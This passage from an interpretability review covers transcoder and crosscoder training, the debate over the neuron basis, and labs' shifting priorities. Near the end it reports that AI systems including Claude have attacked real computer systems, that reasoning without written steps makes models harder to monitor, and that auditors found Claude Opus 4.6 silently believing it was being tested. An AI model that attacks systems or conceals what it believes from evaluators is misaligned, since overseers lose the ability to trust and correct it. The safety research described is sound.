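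The combined model starts with far too many active latents. If each of 26 layers contributed 10 active latents per token, L0 would start at 260, when the goal might be 50. A penalty aimed at 50 from the first step would push thresholds up sharply and could destabilise training. The target therefore started at the L0 expected from the chosen latents and fell to its final value over 50,000 steps. After a crosscoder was trained this way, its decoder directions were still fairly similar to their starting values. This suggests that the single-layer latents were a good starting point, but it could also mean that training stays close to any starting point. Telling these apart would require a comparison with a randomly initialised model.

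Skip connections improved reconstruction at a given L0 for both single-layer transcoders and CLTs. In a CLT, each skip connection runs only from a layer's MLP input to the same layer's output.

The team also compared attribution graphs from the two kinds of transcoder. They ranked the latents in each graph by influence on the output and counted how many it took to reach a given share of the total influence. CLTs needed fewer than single-layer transcoders, as Anthropic had found, and skip connections reduced the number further for both. The published curves come from one prompt on the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter model, though McDougall and colleagues say the pattern held generally. Skip connections may reduce the count partly by moving computation into the skip matrix, which is dense and has no latents to label. That computation is no longer counted, but it is no easier to understand.

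Smaller groups can now use these methods too. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B on a billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. Training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,800 hours. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, used its newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, to announce open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and a Gemma model, and CLT support in the open-source library circuit-tracer. These came out of a joint project in which Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

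### What the laboratories now put first

The laboratories that built these tools have since moved much of their effort elsewhere. DeepMind's team made basic SAE research a lower priority in March 2025, after its SAEs performed worse than linear probes. In the Gemma Scope 2 paper, McDougall and colleagues hoped that people would use the collection for large-scale circuit analysis and for debugging strange model behaviour, and were less excited about new SAE architectures. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and five others, announced the change of direction in December 2025. Ambitious reverse-engineering was no longer the team's main goal. The team now chose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measured its progress on them by experiment.

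*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by contrast, defends the goal of understanding networks completely. It cites progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on.

A different challenge is whether anyone needs learned latents at all. The case for SAEs began with the observation that single neurons respond to unrelated things. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the neurons in MLP blocks are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, their colleague at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its early evidence for superposition.

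Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. The same neuron can still mean different things on different inputs. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

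This seems to conflict with Ameisen and colleagues' results, in which both kinds of transcoder clearly beat neurons on automated measures of interpretability. Both findings can be right, because those measures depend heavily on describing when a unit fires, which is where neurons look worst. In practical tests, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because neurons need no training, a learned dictionary now has to be more useful than they are to justify training it.

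Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on decomposing networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact, the work that produced CLTs. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from the outside. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have actually misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

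In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a newer kind of autoencoder by training one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. Because the bottleneck is text, a person can read it directly, and there are no latents, L0 or thresholds. Auditors used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not force the descriptions to be faithful, so the auditors confirmed their findings by other means.
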